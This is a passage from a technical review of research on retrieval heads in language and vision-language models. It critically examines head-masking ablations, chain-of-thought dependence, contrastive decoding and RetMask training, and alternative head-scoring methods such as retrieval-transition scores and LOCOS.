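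On MuSiQue, the two open-book conditions diverged as more heads were masked. The excess loss for direct answers stayed between about 7 and 10 points at every K, so nearly all of it came from masking the first ten heads. With CoT, the excess loss rose to 17 points by K = 30 and mostly stayed between 16 and 22 after that. A likely reason is that a written chain has to copy a name or fact from the text for each hop, whereas a direct answer copies only the last one. More copying depends more on the weaker retrieval heads and gives errors more chances to compound.

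### How quickly retrieval scores fall

Gema and colleagues also list this model's retrieval scores by rank: 0.94 for the top head, 0.44 for the 10th, 0.27 for the 20th, 0.14 for the 30th and 0.11 for the 40th. The 50th scored 0.09, just below the threshold of 0.1 for a retrieval head, and the 100th scored 0.05. Masking the top 100 therefore disables at least 50 heads that don't qualify, so K = 50 is again the fairer test.

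The results beyond K = 50 support this. Between K = 50 and K = 100, the open-book CoT score fell by 24.0 points when the additional ablated heads came from the ranking and by 20.1 when they were random. That 3.9-point gap is not a real difference, given a standard deviation of 9 points across random draws at K = 100. On direct answers the two drops were 7.8 and 7.3 points. Heads ranked 51 to 100 seem to matter about as much as any others, so the fall to 23.34% is mostly not specific to retrieval heads.

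The results at the largest values of K are suspect for another reason. In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) masked retrieval heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a close successor, as it solved competition maths problems from MATH-500. Masking 30 to 50 heads lowered its score, and masking more than 60 brought it below 10%. They warn that masking too many heads makes responses degrade into incoherent repetition. A model in that state fails at any task that takes several sentences, whether or not it can still find the facts.

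### Where written reasoning stops helping

With no heads masked, Llama scored 11.0 points higher on open-book questions with CoT than without it. That advantage shrank to 8.4 points with 20 retrieval heads masked and 3.5 with 30. With 50 masked, it was 0.7 points, which is within the sampling error. With 60 masked, the model scored 4.2 points higher when it answered directly.

Masking 50 retrieval heads removed almost all of CoT's benefit, while masking 50 random heads removed little of it, leaving a gain of 9.2 points. This contrast is the experiment's best evidence that CoT depends especially on retrieval heads, because scores in both conditions had plenty of room to fall and K = 50 is close to the number of heads that qualify as retrieval heads. Masking enough random heads eventually had the same effect. CoT's advantage fell to 3.8 points at 80 random heads and became a disadvantage of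 2.7 points at 90, so CoT is also more fragile in general than answering directly.

Gema and colleagues conclude that retrieval heads are crucial for chaining steps together, because masking the top 20 takes performance with CoT below performance without it. But they compare the masked model's score with CoT (57.92%) with the intact model's score on direct answers (58.83%). With the same 20 heads masked, the model scored only 49.52% on direct answers, so CoT still raised its score by 8.4 percentage points.

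The turning point also comes from a single model. In the paper's other tests, CoT raised the open-book score of an intact Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 by 1.7 points and lowered that of Qwen2-7B-Instruct by 2.4, so an ablation would have little or no benefit to remove. But MuSiQue scores also depend on a small set of heads in newer models. In later work on non-literal retrieval, Gema and colleagues masked 50 heads selected by their output, and Qwen3-8B's score fell from 0.55 to 0.08.

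### Without the source text

Without the document, the model still has to use its own earlier steps. For example, when it writes that Kenya's crying stone lies along a highway, the word "Kenya" comes from the sentence it has just written, not from the question. If the top retrieval heads were essential for carrying intermediate results forward, masking them should have hurt closed-book CoT more than masking random heads.

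Across all ten values of K, removing retrieval heads lowered the score by an average of only 0.7 points more than removing random heads. At K = 100 the two scores were 7.32% and 7.43%, and at K = 50 the model did slightly better without its retrieval heads than without random ones.

The small closed-book difference could be a floor effect, since the intact model scored only 14.61%. This objection is strongest at K = 100, where both kinds of masking reduced the score to about what the intact model got without CoT, and many of the remaining correct answers may have been guesses. It is weaker at smaller K. In the open-book CoT test at K = 50, the excess loss was 27% of the score that survived random masking. The same share of the closed-book score would be 3.5 points, several times the sampling error, but the measured excess loss was −0.4 points. Repeating this calculation at every K gives an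 expected average of 3.3 points, compared with the observed 0.7. The closed-book test could therefore have detected an effect proportionally as strong as the open-book one, but it could easily have missed a weaker one.

TriviaQA avoids the floor effect for direct answers, because the intact Llama answered 56.58% of its trivia questions from memory. With 50 retrieval heads masked, the model scored 54.32%, compared with 53.17% when 50 random heads were masked. With 100 heads masked, the scores were 52.56% and 47.04%. Recall from the weights therefore doesn't depend more on retrieval heads than on other heads, which agrees with Mistral's direct answers on MMLU. The paper has no comparable benchmark that tests closed-book reasoning with CoT from a high starting score.

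The natural explanation is that CoT loses more than direct answering on open-book MuSiQue because it makes the model read more from the document. This would also explain why the excess loss disappears when there is no document.

Two other explanations are harder to rule out. The model might recall a second time that Tuju is Kenyan instead of copying the word from its previous step. A stricter test would use intermediate results that the model could not simply remember, such as sums. These heads may also specialize in copying over long distances, since the needle test selects them on texts of thousands of tokens, and other heads may handle a word from the previous sentence. Against the second explanation, Ma and Okazaki found copying errors on very short prompts. Asked to introduce a company called Chengdu Push Bio-technology, their masked model shortened the name to "Chengdu" and garbled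 the street address, while the same model with other heads masked reproduced both correctly. One hand-picked response can't settle whether distance matters, but it shows that the damage can also occur in short texts.

### Contrasting the model with a masked copy

The ablation was a preliminary to the paper's main purpose, which was to improve answers. If masking retrieval heads makes a model ignore its context, the difference between the intact model and the masked one should indicate what the context supports. Gema and colleagues run both on the same text and choose each token from the distribution

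$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto \exp\left[(1+\alpha)\log p_{\text{base}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \alpha \log p_{\text{masked}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

where $x_t$ is the next token, $x_{<t}$ the text before it, and $\alpha$ the strength of the contrast. This is the same as multiplying the intact model's probability by $(p_{\text{base}}/p_{\text{masked}})^{\alpha}$, so tokens gain if masking makes them less likely. Suppose the intact model gives "Kenya" a probability of 50% and "Uganda" 40%, and the masked copy gives them 30% and 60%. With $\alpha = 1$, the unnormalized scores are 0.5²/0.3 = 0.83 and 0.4²/0.6 = 0.27. The ratio in favour of "Kenya" rises from 1.25 to about 3.

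One version of the method keeps $\alpha$ fixed. The other sets it at every token to the entropy of the intact model's distribution, a measure of how uncertain the model is:

$$\alpha = -\sum_{x_t} p_{\text{base}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \log p_{\text{base}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

When the model is nearly sure of the next token, $\alpha$ is close to zero and the masked copy has almost no influence.

On open-book MuSiQue with CoT, the entropy version raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 69.84% to 74.47%. This was the best result across ten settings for the number of masked heads, but all ten beat the ordinary model. Direct answers also improved, from 58.83% to 61.98%. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 gained 5.4 points with CoT and 4.7 without, and Qwen2-7B-Instruct gained 7.4 and 3.5. The larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct gained 0.5 with CoT and 1.3 without.

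Contrasting a model with any damaged copy of itself might improve its answers, so the random-head control is needed here too. When the copy had 10 random heads masked, the CoT score was 69.40%, no better than without the method. But with 100 heads masked, the random-head copy raised the direct-answer score to 61.76%, compared with 59.78% for the retrieval-head copy. The benefit specific to retrieval heads therefore comes from the top-ranked heads, as did most of the ablation damage.

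Gema and colleagues conclude that their method improves the transfer of information between reasoning steps. The closed-book results with CoT give this little support. The entropy version lowered Llama-3-8B's score from 14.61% to 13.90%, left Qwen2's at 8.23%, and raised the other two models' scores by less than half a point. Results from context-aware decoding, an older method that contrasts the model's outputs with and without the source text, also suggest that the gain comes from better use of the document. With CoT, it brought Llama-3-8B to 73.02%, most of the way to the 74.47% from masking heads. The two methods aren't equivalent, though, since context-aware decoding slightly lowered the score on direct answers.

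### Training against a masked copy

Running two models for every token takes a lot of compute, and other researchers have instead used masked copies to produce training data. *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization* (2025) trains a model to tell faithful answers from unfaithful ones made by masking retrieval heads, and reports more faithful long-form answers. Ma and Okazaki's method, RetMask, is meant to improve long-context ability in general.

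RetMask first collects two responses to each of nearly 300,000 ordinary chat requests: $y_w$ from the intact model and $y_l$ from a copy with its retrieval heads masked. It then trains the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard way of teaching a model to favour one response over another. The training minimizes

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

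where $x$ is the request, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the original, $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\beta$ a constant. The loss falls as the intact model's response becomes more likely, relative to the frozen copy, than the masked model's response.

RetMask, with 40 retrieval heads masked to produce the rejected responses, raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score on the long-context benchmark HELMET from 46.40 to 48.68 on inputs of 128,000 tokens. Masking 40 non-retrieval heads instead raised it to 47.19, so about a third of the gain didn't depend on retrieval heads. The effect specific to retrieval heads was clearest in re-ranking passages by relevance, where RetMask raised the score from 13.73 to 18.16 and both controls that masked other heads lowered it. RetMask improved these scores even though the training requests averaged only 64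 tokens.

Qwen3-8B gained less, rising from 44.73 to 45.62, and RetMask's advantage over the random-head control is doubtful. The control scored 45.86 in the paper's main table, slightly above RetMask, but 45.37 in the breakdown by task, slightly below. Each figure comes from a single training run. Ma and Okazaki attribute the weak result to Qwen3's retrieval scores being spread over more heads, which lets the remaining heads compensate when some are masked.

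The training strengthened the heads it targeted. In Llama-3.1, the retrieval scores of the 40 masked heads rose by 0.051 on average, while those of the other heads barely changed. But mathematical reasoning didn't improve. On MATH-500, Llama-3.1 fell from 53% to 52%, and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, another of the trained models, fell from 87% to 83%. Qwen3 stayed at 97%, where it had little room to improve. Llama-3.1's MATH-500 score had collapsed when Ma and Okazaki masked many of its top-ranked heads, so the model may well need some of them to solve these problems. Stronger copying didn't help it solve more of them, though, which suggests that its usual mistakes in maths have causes other than failed retrieval.

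## Vision-language models and the problem of longer answers

In Llama-3-8B, masking many retrieval heads reduced accuracy more when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* reports the same pattern in a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. The paper also points out that answers with written steps are longer, a difference that had already complicated the comparison in Mistral.

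### Finding heads that read images

The copying score of Wu and colleagues fails when the needle is a picture, because the prompt contains no words for the model to copy. The researchers instead measured how much attention each head gives to the evidence while the model reads the question. If $q$ is the set of question tokens, $G$ the set of evidence tokens (text, or the tokens that encode an image) and $A^h_{ij}$ the attention weight of head $h$ from token $i$ to token $j$, the score is

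$$S_h = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{i \in q}\,\sum_{j \in G} A^h_{ij}$$

If a question has two tokens, and a head gives the needle 30% of its attention from one and 50% from the other, the head's score is the average, 0.4. Some heads attend to certain positions regardless of the question, so the researchers computed the score again with "N/A" in place of the question and subtracted it from the original score.

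They scored heads on four needle tasks:

- In text retrieval, the needle is a sentence such as "The beacon over the hill is a lighthouse", hidden among unrelated text and images.
- In rendered-text retrieval, the needle is a picture of the same sentence.
- In image retrieval, the needle is a small image inside a larger one, and the model has to pick it out from several candidates.
- In identical-image retrieval, the model has to decide whether a given image appears in the haystack.

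The six models were Qwen2.5-VL (7B and 32B), Qwen3-VL (8B and 32B) and Gemma 3 (12B and 27B). The researchers ran each task at five lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens and took the top 5% of heads for each task. That is 58 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, which they used for most of the masking. Of that model's text-retrieval heads, 46 were already in the top 5% of Qwen3-8B, its text-only predecessor. Across the six models, the lists for text and images shared 51% of their heads on average, and the lists for text and rendered text shared 79%. The models therefore retrieve text from a picture largely with the heads they use for ordinary text.

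The researchers masked a head by setting its attention weights to zero, both while the model processed the prompt and while it generated text. On image retrieval, masking the selected heads lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 55.0% to zero. Masking 58 random heads lowered it to 35.7%, and masking 58 random heads from the same layers as the selected ones lowered it to 22.8%. More than half of the loss would have occurred with other heads from those layers. Guessing among the candidates would score above zero, so the model with the selected heads masked probably often failed to name a candidate at all.

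### Questions about long documents

The researchers then tested Qwen3-VL-8B on two sets of questions about long documents with text and images. The table gives its scores as percentages.

| Benchmark | No heads masked | Random heads masked | Retrieval heads masked | Excess loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLongBench-Doc | 48.2 | 32.2 | 5.7 | 26.5 |
| SlideVQA | 71.2 | 52.6 | 8.9 | 43.7 |

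The excess losses are large, and the random-head scores were high enough to allow large further drops. But the researchers masked every head on any of the four lists, which must be more than 58 heads. If the text and image lists overlap by the average amount, those two alone contain about 86.

The number of masked heads matters because masking too many makes the model repeat itself, as Ma and Okazaki found in Llama. With the top 1% of image-retrieval heads masked, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 23.3% on MMLongBench-Doc, and 1.0% of its outputs were repetitive. With 5% masked, it scored 10.0%, and 6.4% of its outputs were repetitive. With 10% masked, the figures were 3.3% and 28.4%. The 5.7% in the table lies between the last two scores, so some of those answers were probably repetitive too. The 1% result is easier to interpret because the model kept writing normally. Masking about a dozen heads roughly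 halved the score, a larger drop than masking several times as many random heads caused.

In *Mechanistic Insights into Functional Sparsity in Multimodal LLMs via CoRe Heads*, Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2026) masked 5 to 30 heads in Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-OneVision and found the same pattern on the wider MMLongBench collection. Masking the top-ranked heads hurt performance, while masking the bottom-ranked ones had little effect.

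### Direct answers and written steps

The comparison with CoT used four benchmarks of exam questions and maths problems with images: MMMU, MMMU-Pro, MathVision and MathVista. With the same heads masked, Qwen3-VL-8B lost an average of 24.3 points when it answered directly and 38.8 when it reasoned first. Masking random heads did much less damage. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* suggests that multi-step reasoning relies more on "repeated grounding", in which the model keeps returning to the image and the question. It adds that the drop may also be larger because the model writes longer answers while the heads are masked.

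Both figures are drops from the intact model's score, not excess losses, and the intact model may have scored differently with and without CoT. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports that the unmasked Qwen3-VL-8B scores 62.9% on a subset of MathVista without CoT and 72.9% with it. If masking reduced both scores to the same level, the CoT drop would be 10 points larger simply because the CoT score started 10 points higher.

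The researchers also print six failures from the masked model's written reasoning. When asked for the power output of a gas turbine, the model replied that the problem didn't give enough information. The researchers blame lost access to the diagram, but the model listed the turbine's efficiency among the missing facts, and the question's text gives it as 88%. For a problem about two congruent squares with sides of 15, the model began with "two congruent rectangles, each of area 100". Given a table of the numbers from 1 to 9, it invented rows that ran up to 27. When asked to read a length off a ruler, it answered 0 cm.

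In all six examples, the errors start in the opening sentences. If small errors were building up over a long answer, we would expect solutions to begin well and go wrong later. Six examples chosen by the researchers can't show whether early or late first errors are more common, but counting where the first error falls in each solution would be an easy way to check.

A model that can't read the question should fail at direct answers too, so these examples don't explain why CoT lost more. Part of the reason may be that the masked model stopped guessing. Three of the six questions were multiple-choice, and in all three the model ended without choosing an option. A guessed letter is sometimes right, but a chain of reasoning that ends in "not enough information" scores nothing. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) describes a related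 failure in text-only problems, where a model with selected heads ablated kept producing reasoning-like text but never reached the words "The answer is".

### How small errors add up

Suppose that masking adds a 2% chance of a fatal error to every step, meaning an error from which the model can't recover. A one-step answer survives the masking 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, an answer of $n$ steps survives with probability

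$$(1 - 0.02)^n$$

which for twenty steps is $0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$. Masking costs the short answer 2% of its successes and the long one 33%, although no step in the long answer depends on the heads any more than the single step in the short one. A larger drop with CoT therefore doesn't by itself show that reasoning needs more retrieval.

Subtracting a random-head control doesn't correct for answer length. Suppose that masking random heads adds a 1% risk of error per step and masking retrieval heads adds 2%. A model that would otherwise get everything right then gets 99% of one-step answers right with random heads masked and 98% with retrieval heads masked. For twenty-step answers, the figures are about 82% and 67%. The excess loss from masking retrieval heads is therefore 1 point for the short answer and 15 for the long one, even though the risk per step is the same for both.

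The 2% figure is invented, and real models sometimes notice and correct a mistake, which would weaken the effect. Llama-3-8B's closed-book results with CoT are also some evidence that length isn't the whole explanation, since the excess loss was close to zero even though the model wrote out its steps.

If reasoning depends on going back to the input, masking the retrieval heads should damage the steps that use a fact from the input, whereas if the cause is the length of the answer, the damage should be spread over all the steps. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by supplying correct earlier steps, matching the lengths of the answers, or masking the heads only at chosen steps.

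### Supplying the earlier steps

If the prompt contains correct earlier steps and the model writes only the next one, errors can't accumulate. Two studies come close to this design. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Mirrors*, split 570 text problems into 3,402 sub-questions and labelled each with the kind of work it needs, such as retrieval or calculation. They trained a classifier to identify the kind of work from the heads' outputs, and ranked heads by how much they contributed to its classifications. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, did much the same with problems about images.

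Both papers describe finding the heads with prompts that included the earlier sub-questions and their answers. If the masking tests used the same prompts, with correct answers, a mistake in one step could not carry over to the next.

On retrieval sub-questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 84.7% with random heads masked and 8.2% with the same number of retrieval heads masked. For Qwen3-8B, the scores were 75.3% and 38.2%. The measure is lenient because it counts an answer as unaffected if it stays close enough in wording or meaning. Even so, the damage to a single retrieval step is far larger than 2%, and errors don't need to build up over many steps to explain it.

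Depending on the model, masking retrieval heads can also damage steps that don't involve retrieval. On sub-questions that call for stored knowledge, masking Qwen3-8B's retrieval heads did no harm (57.6%, against 53.5% with random heads masked). Masking Llama-3.1-8B's retrieval heads lowered the score from 83.8% to 33.3%, a larger drop than masking the heads selected for recalling knowledge caused. Evidently, either the Llama heads do more than retrieve from the context, or masking them disrupts the model in general.

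The same difficulty is more serious in the image study. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, masking the 10% of heads ranked highest for inference lowered the score on inference sub-questions from 85.3% to 1.3%. A score this low may mean that the model stopped producing usable answers, since masking 10% of heads also made Qwen3-VL-8B repeat itself in more than a quarter of its outputs.

Neither study compares these single steps with direct answers to the whole problem, so neither shows how much of a drop in CoT performance comes from longer answers.

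### Matching the lengths

Researchers can match the lengths of two answers by filling the shorter one with meaningless tokens, as Wei and colleagues did with rows of dots. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) instead replaces a model's finished reasoning with padding of equal length and then recomputes the probability of the decision. Neither experiment masked heads, but either method would work with masking. However, padding can't reproduce the effect of a false statement that misleads the model later.

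Another option is to test the model without letting it write any reasoning. In *Look at Where You Think*, Wang, Wu and Wang (2026) studied Qwen3.5-4B, a vision-language model that reasons at length before it answers. They ranked its 128 standard attention heads by how strongly each attends to the part of an image that holds the answer. In one test, they gave the model an empty reasoning block and read its preferred option directly. Zeroing eight top-ranked heads lowered accuracy on 95 questions about small details from 52.6% to 36.8%, while zeroing eight random heads from the same layers left it at 52.6%. The sample is small, and the drop amounts to 15 questions, but it can't be due to errors building up in written reasoning, because the model wrote none.

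Wang and colleagues also let the model reason as usual, which took an average of 4,678 tokens per answer. Over three benchmarks, zeroing four top-ranked heads lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 60.3%, while zeroing four random heads from the same layers lowered it only to 73.5%. General damage from removing heads therefore doesn't always build up as answers get longer. On V\*, the benchmark that supplied the 95 questions, the excess loss was 14.1 points with reasoning and 15.8 without. This similarity doesn't prove that reasoning adds no dependence on these heads, because they masked four heads in the test with reasoning and eight in the test without. Masking the same heads in both tests would show whether it does for this model.

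Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, tested eleven vision-language models on another kind of short answer, the coordinates of a box around an object. Masking the top 20 heads lowered accuracy by up to 80 points, while masking 20 random heads had little effect. The masked models could still write boxes in the correct format but put them in the wrong place.

### Masking at chosen moments

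*Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* includes a simple version of this control. On the needle tasks, masking the heads only while the model wrote its answer did much less harm than masking them while it read the prompt as well. Much of the damage therefore happened before the model began its answer, so the answer's length can't explain that part. A next test would be to mask the heads while the model reads one of the reasoning benchmarks and restore them before it writes. If masking still hurt CoT more than direct answering, the cause could not be that CoT writes more text with the heads masked.

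The researchers also tried blocking only the connections from the evidence to the question and the answer, leaving the heads otherwise intact. Accuracy fell from 100% to 20.6% on text retrieval and from 55% to zero on image retrieval. This is better evidence that the loss comes from missing information, but the test requires knowing where the relevant evidence is in the context, and the researchers ran it only on needle tasks.

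Wang and colleagues identify when masking should matter most during longer reasoning. They compared how much attention their top-ranked heads gave to the object being discussed and to a background patch of the same size. When the model was stating a fact about the image, the object received 77% of the combined attention in the first half of the reasoning and 72% in the second. When the model stated the final answer, the object's share was 50%, as expected by chance. These results fit the idea that the model attends to the image again as it reasons, but attention alone doesn't show that it uses the information. Researchers could test this directly by masking these heads only where the reasoning states a visual fact, then comparing the effect with that of masking them at the same number of other positions. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) applies such position-specific masking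 to counting in long lists, but none of the image studies has done so for written reasoning.

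## Retrieval heads identified by translation, by meaning and by moment

Most of these ablations use a copying score that rises only when a head's attention peaks on the very word that the model is writing. Written reasoning rarely copies the context so literally. A model rephrases the question, combines facts it has read, and takes words from a new place every few tokens. Three studies from 2026 use other definitions: heads that connect a word with its translation, heads whose output favours the right answer, and heads that are copying at one particular token. The definition affects how much chain of thought seems to depend on retrieval.

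### Heads that connect a word with its translation

In *Bridging Latent Reasoning and Target-Language Generation via Retrieval-Transition Heads*, Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) studied models that read in one language and write in another. They first ran the needle test with the ordinary copying score in English, German, Chinese and Swahili, and found that the languages shared many retrieval heads. In Qwen2.5-7B, 200 heads qualified in at least one language, and 118 of those in all four. In Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 171 and 85.

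They then changed the test so that the needle and the surrounding text were in English but the model had to answer in another language. One needle recommends a walk in Beijing's Chaoyang Park and a cup of espresso in the evening. In German, "walk" becomes "Spaziergang", which the copying score can't match to anything in the English text. Another language model therefore paired each token of the answer with the needle tokens that it translates. If $y_t$ is the token written at step $t$, $T(y_t)$ the set of needle tokens paired with it, $a^{h,t}_i$ the attention of head $h$ to position $i$, and $N$ the number of tokens, then

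$$\text{retrieval-transition score of } h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_i a^{h,t}_i \in T(y_t)\right]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A head gets credit if its attention peaks on "walk" as the model writes "Spaziergang". Patel and colleagues call the top-scoring heads retrieval-transition heads. They chose English as the source language because earlier research suggests that multilingual models reason in an internal form that is close to English, whatever language they write in. To find the heads for English output, they used a Chinese needle.

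A bilingual annotator checked the token pairing in 50 English–Chinese examples and found that 67% of the links were correct, and that the pairing included 87% of the links it should have. These errors may not matter much for the ranking of heads. When GPT-4.1 did the pairing instead, the top 25 heads for English were the same, as were 23 of the top 25 for Chinese.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the top 15 transition heads and the top 15 ordinary retrieval heads have only two heads in common for English, German and Swahili, and six for Chinese. Patel and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of head have different functions. But the top-25 lists share 8 to 10 heads, depending on the language, and the top-50 lists share 26 to 30. Two random lists of 25 from this model's 784 heads would share fewer than one on average, so the two kinds of head are related. In the main experiment, which masked 25 heads, over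 a third of the masked heads were probably the same in both conditions. Transition heads are mostly in the middle layers, while the language-specific retrieval heads are mostly in the last ones.

### What masking the transition heads did

The researchers masked 25 retrieval heads, 25 transition heads or 25 random heads while the models answered questions from four multilingual benchmarks. On MMLU-ProX, a set of exam questions with up to ten options each, Llama-3.1-8B answered 43.59% of the English questions correctly with no heads masked, 41.70% with random heads masked, 17.03% with retrieval heads masked and 11.42% with transition heads masked. The last score is close to what guessing would get, which is at least 10%, so these results may understate the difference between the two kinds of head.

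MGSM, which contains 250 school maths problems in each language, gives a clearer contrast. The table shows the percentage solved.

| Model and language | No heads masked | 25 random | 25 retrieval | 25 transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, English | 73.2 | 69.2 | 56.0 | 3.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Chinese | 62.4 | 55.6 | 42.0 | 5.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, German | 59.2 | 56.0 | 38.8 | 15.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Swahili | 48.0 | 27.2 | 18.8 | 2.4 |
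| Qwen2.5-7B, English | 33.6 | 32.0 | 31.2 | 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Chinese | 31.6 | 27.2 | 22.8 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, German | 27.2 | 30.0 | 21.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Swahili | 6.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.8 |

On the English problems, Llama's excess loss was 13.2 points for retrieval heads and 65.6 for transition heads. Llama's average drop was 54 points from masking transition heads and 21.8 from masking retrieval heads, a ratio of about 2.5. The paper's introduction incorrectly gives this ratio as over 3. Qwen's ratio is 3.4.

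Masking transition heads didn't always lower scores more than masking retrieval heads. On the Chinese questions of MMLU-ProX, Llama scored 24.76% with transition heads masked and 20.70% with retrieval heads masked. Patel and colleagues mention Swahili as the exception on this benchmark, but the Swahili scores under the two kinds of masking differed by little more than a point in either model. Llama also did slightly better in German without its transition heads than without its retrieval heads on MLQA and XQuAD, two benchmarks that ask for a short answer from a passage.

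The tests of ordinary retrieval heads repeat the Mistral experiment on a newer model. With 15 retrieval heads masked, Llama solved 72.0% of the English maths problems, compared with 72.4% when 15 random heads were masked. With 50 masked, the scores were 20.8% and 67.2%. Masking the 15 strongest copying heads therefore made almost no difference, and accuracy fell only when the researchers masked weaker ones too. On open-book MuSiQue, by contrast, masking just the first ten heads hurt Llama-3-8B. Perhaps other heads can compensate for the loss of the first 15 on short word problems. Oddly, with those 15 masked, Llama's Chinese and Swahili scores on MGSM were exactly those of the intact model, 62.4% and 48.0%, although masking 15 random heads lowered its Swahili score by 19.6 points.

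Two features of the controls weaken the comparison between the two kinds of head. Masking 15 random heads lowered Qwen's German score on MMLU-ProX by 10.6 points, while masking 25 lowered it by only 1.0, so the result depends heavily on which random heads are chosen. The paper's error margins omit this variation because they reflect only the number of questions. The random heads also were not restricted to particular layers. Layer-matched sets like Huang's would show whether masking any heads in the middle layers does similar damage.

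The masking may not have worked as described. Patel and colleagues set all of a head's attention logits to minus one billion and say this brings its attention weights close to zero. But equal logits produce equal weights, however low the logits are. Unless the code does something else, a masked head still outputs an average of the values, as it would with a zeroed query.

The main limitation is that the researchers used a CoT prompt on all four benchmarks, so they have no scores for direct answers with the same heads masked. They conclude that transition heads are more vital than retrieval heads for CoT reasoning, but a model that can no longer connect meaning to output words might fail at direct answers too. The needle test that identifies these heads requires only a translated sentence, with no reasoning.

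### Failed reasoning or a failed answer

A model can reason correctly and still fail to give the right final answer. In one German example, Qwen2.5-7B had to solve 14 = w + 23 and choose from four options. With its transition heads masked, it subtracted correctly and got −9, but misread the list of options and concluded that −9 was not there, although it was option B. In another, it had to judge two mathematical statements. It correctly found the first false and the second true, but then repeated itself until it reached the length limit and never chose an option.

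Very low scores on multiple-choice questions suggest that such failures were common. With transition heads masked, Llama answered 2.35% of the German questions on MMLU-ProX correctly, and Qwen answered 7.07%. Random guessing would have scored higher, so both models must often have failed to give an answer that the scoring could recognize. These failures of language or format are weak evidence of whether the models could still reason.

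Patel and colleagues had a larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, classify Qwen2.5-7B's mistakes as a lack of coherence, a failure to retrieve, or something else. They included only questions that Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly when intact and wrongly under both kinds of masking. On English MMLU-ProX, the larger model attributed 10% of the mistakes to a lack of coherence when retrieval heads were masked and 31% when transition heads were masked. The figures were 13% and 64% in German, and 84% and 93% in Swahili. One of the researchers independently classified 50 responses and agreed with the larger model on 39.

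The incoherent responses support the idea that transition heads help the model produce text in a given language. The other two categories are less useful because no category covers bad reasoning. The instructions define a failure to retrieve as fluent text that reaches the wrong answer because of missing, incorrect or invented information, and give the −9 response as an example. A calculation error would probably count as one too. With transition heads masked, 45 of 52 failures on the English maths problems were classed as failures to retrieve, but those 45 could include arithmetic mistakes, misread questions and correct solutions with no final choice.

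The maths failure counts in this analysis also don't match the reported scores. The intact Qwen solved 6.4% of the 250 Swahili problems, which is 16, but the failure counts include 22 Swahili problems that it supposedly solved. The counts must come from a different run or a different way of marking. Marking that rejects correct answers in an unexpected format could explain the difference, and perhaps also why Qwen's English score was less than half of Llama's. If so, some of the losses in the MGSM table might be correct answers rejected for their format. The researchers didn't classify Llama's mistakes, although its maths score fell furthest.

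An intact copy of the model could help separate these failures. If it could usually pick the right answer from the masked model's reasoning, the reasoning had survived and the damage was in the final answer.

### Heads that write the answer

The translation test still ranks heads by where they attend. In later work on non-literal retrieval, Gema and colleagues rank them by what they write, using a method called Logit-Contribution Scoring (LOCOS). Suppose a text mentions that Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower, and the question is who has been to Paris. Just before the model outputs "Yuki", a useful head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" and make that name more likely. The copying score gives the head no credit for this, because the words it attends to don't match the word the model outputs.

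LOCOS measures the push. A model turns the final residual stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary, also called a logit, and it does so with one vector $u_y$ per token $y$. The contribution of a head to the logit of the correct token $y$ from position $j$ is

$$\phi_j = A_{tj}\, u_y^{\top} W_O v_j$$

where $A_{tj}$ is the attention from the current position $t$ to position $j$, and $W_O v_j$ is what the head would write if it attended only to $j$. A head that gives "Eiffel Tower" 30% of its attention but writes nothing in the direction of "Yuki" contributes zero. Another head with 8% of its attention there may contribute a lot.

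A head could also favour "Yuki" wherever it attends, perhaps because the name is common. To exclude this, the method subtracts what a stretch of ordinary text of the same length contributes. If $G$ is the set of needle tokens and $n$ the number of positions, the head's score is the average, over all the answer tokens, of

$$\sum_{j \in G}\phi_j \;-\; \frac{|G|}{n-|G|}\sum_{j \notin G}\phi_j$$

In the paper's illustration, a 12-token needle in a text of 3,000 tokens contributes 4.7. The other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3, an average of 0.23 for every 12 tokens. The needle therefore contributes about 4.5 more than the average for 12 tokens of the remaining text, or about 20 times as much.

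The researchers ablated a head by replacing its query with its average over 50 sample texts, which makes the head spread its attention roughly evenly, whatever the text is about. They call this mean ablation, although it fixes the query and not the head's output. They tested it on NoLiMa, a version of the needle test in which the question and the needle share few words, and scored answers by ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 1. Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 with no heads ablated, 0.000 with 50 heads chosen by LOCOS ablated, and 0.292 with 50 chosen by the copying score ablated. With random heads ablated, the score never fell below 0.358.

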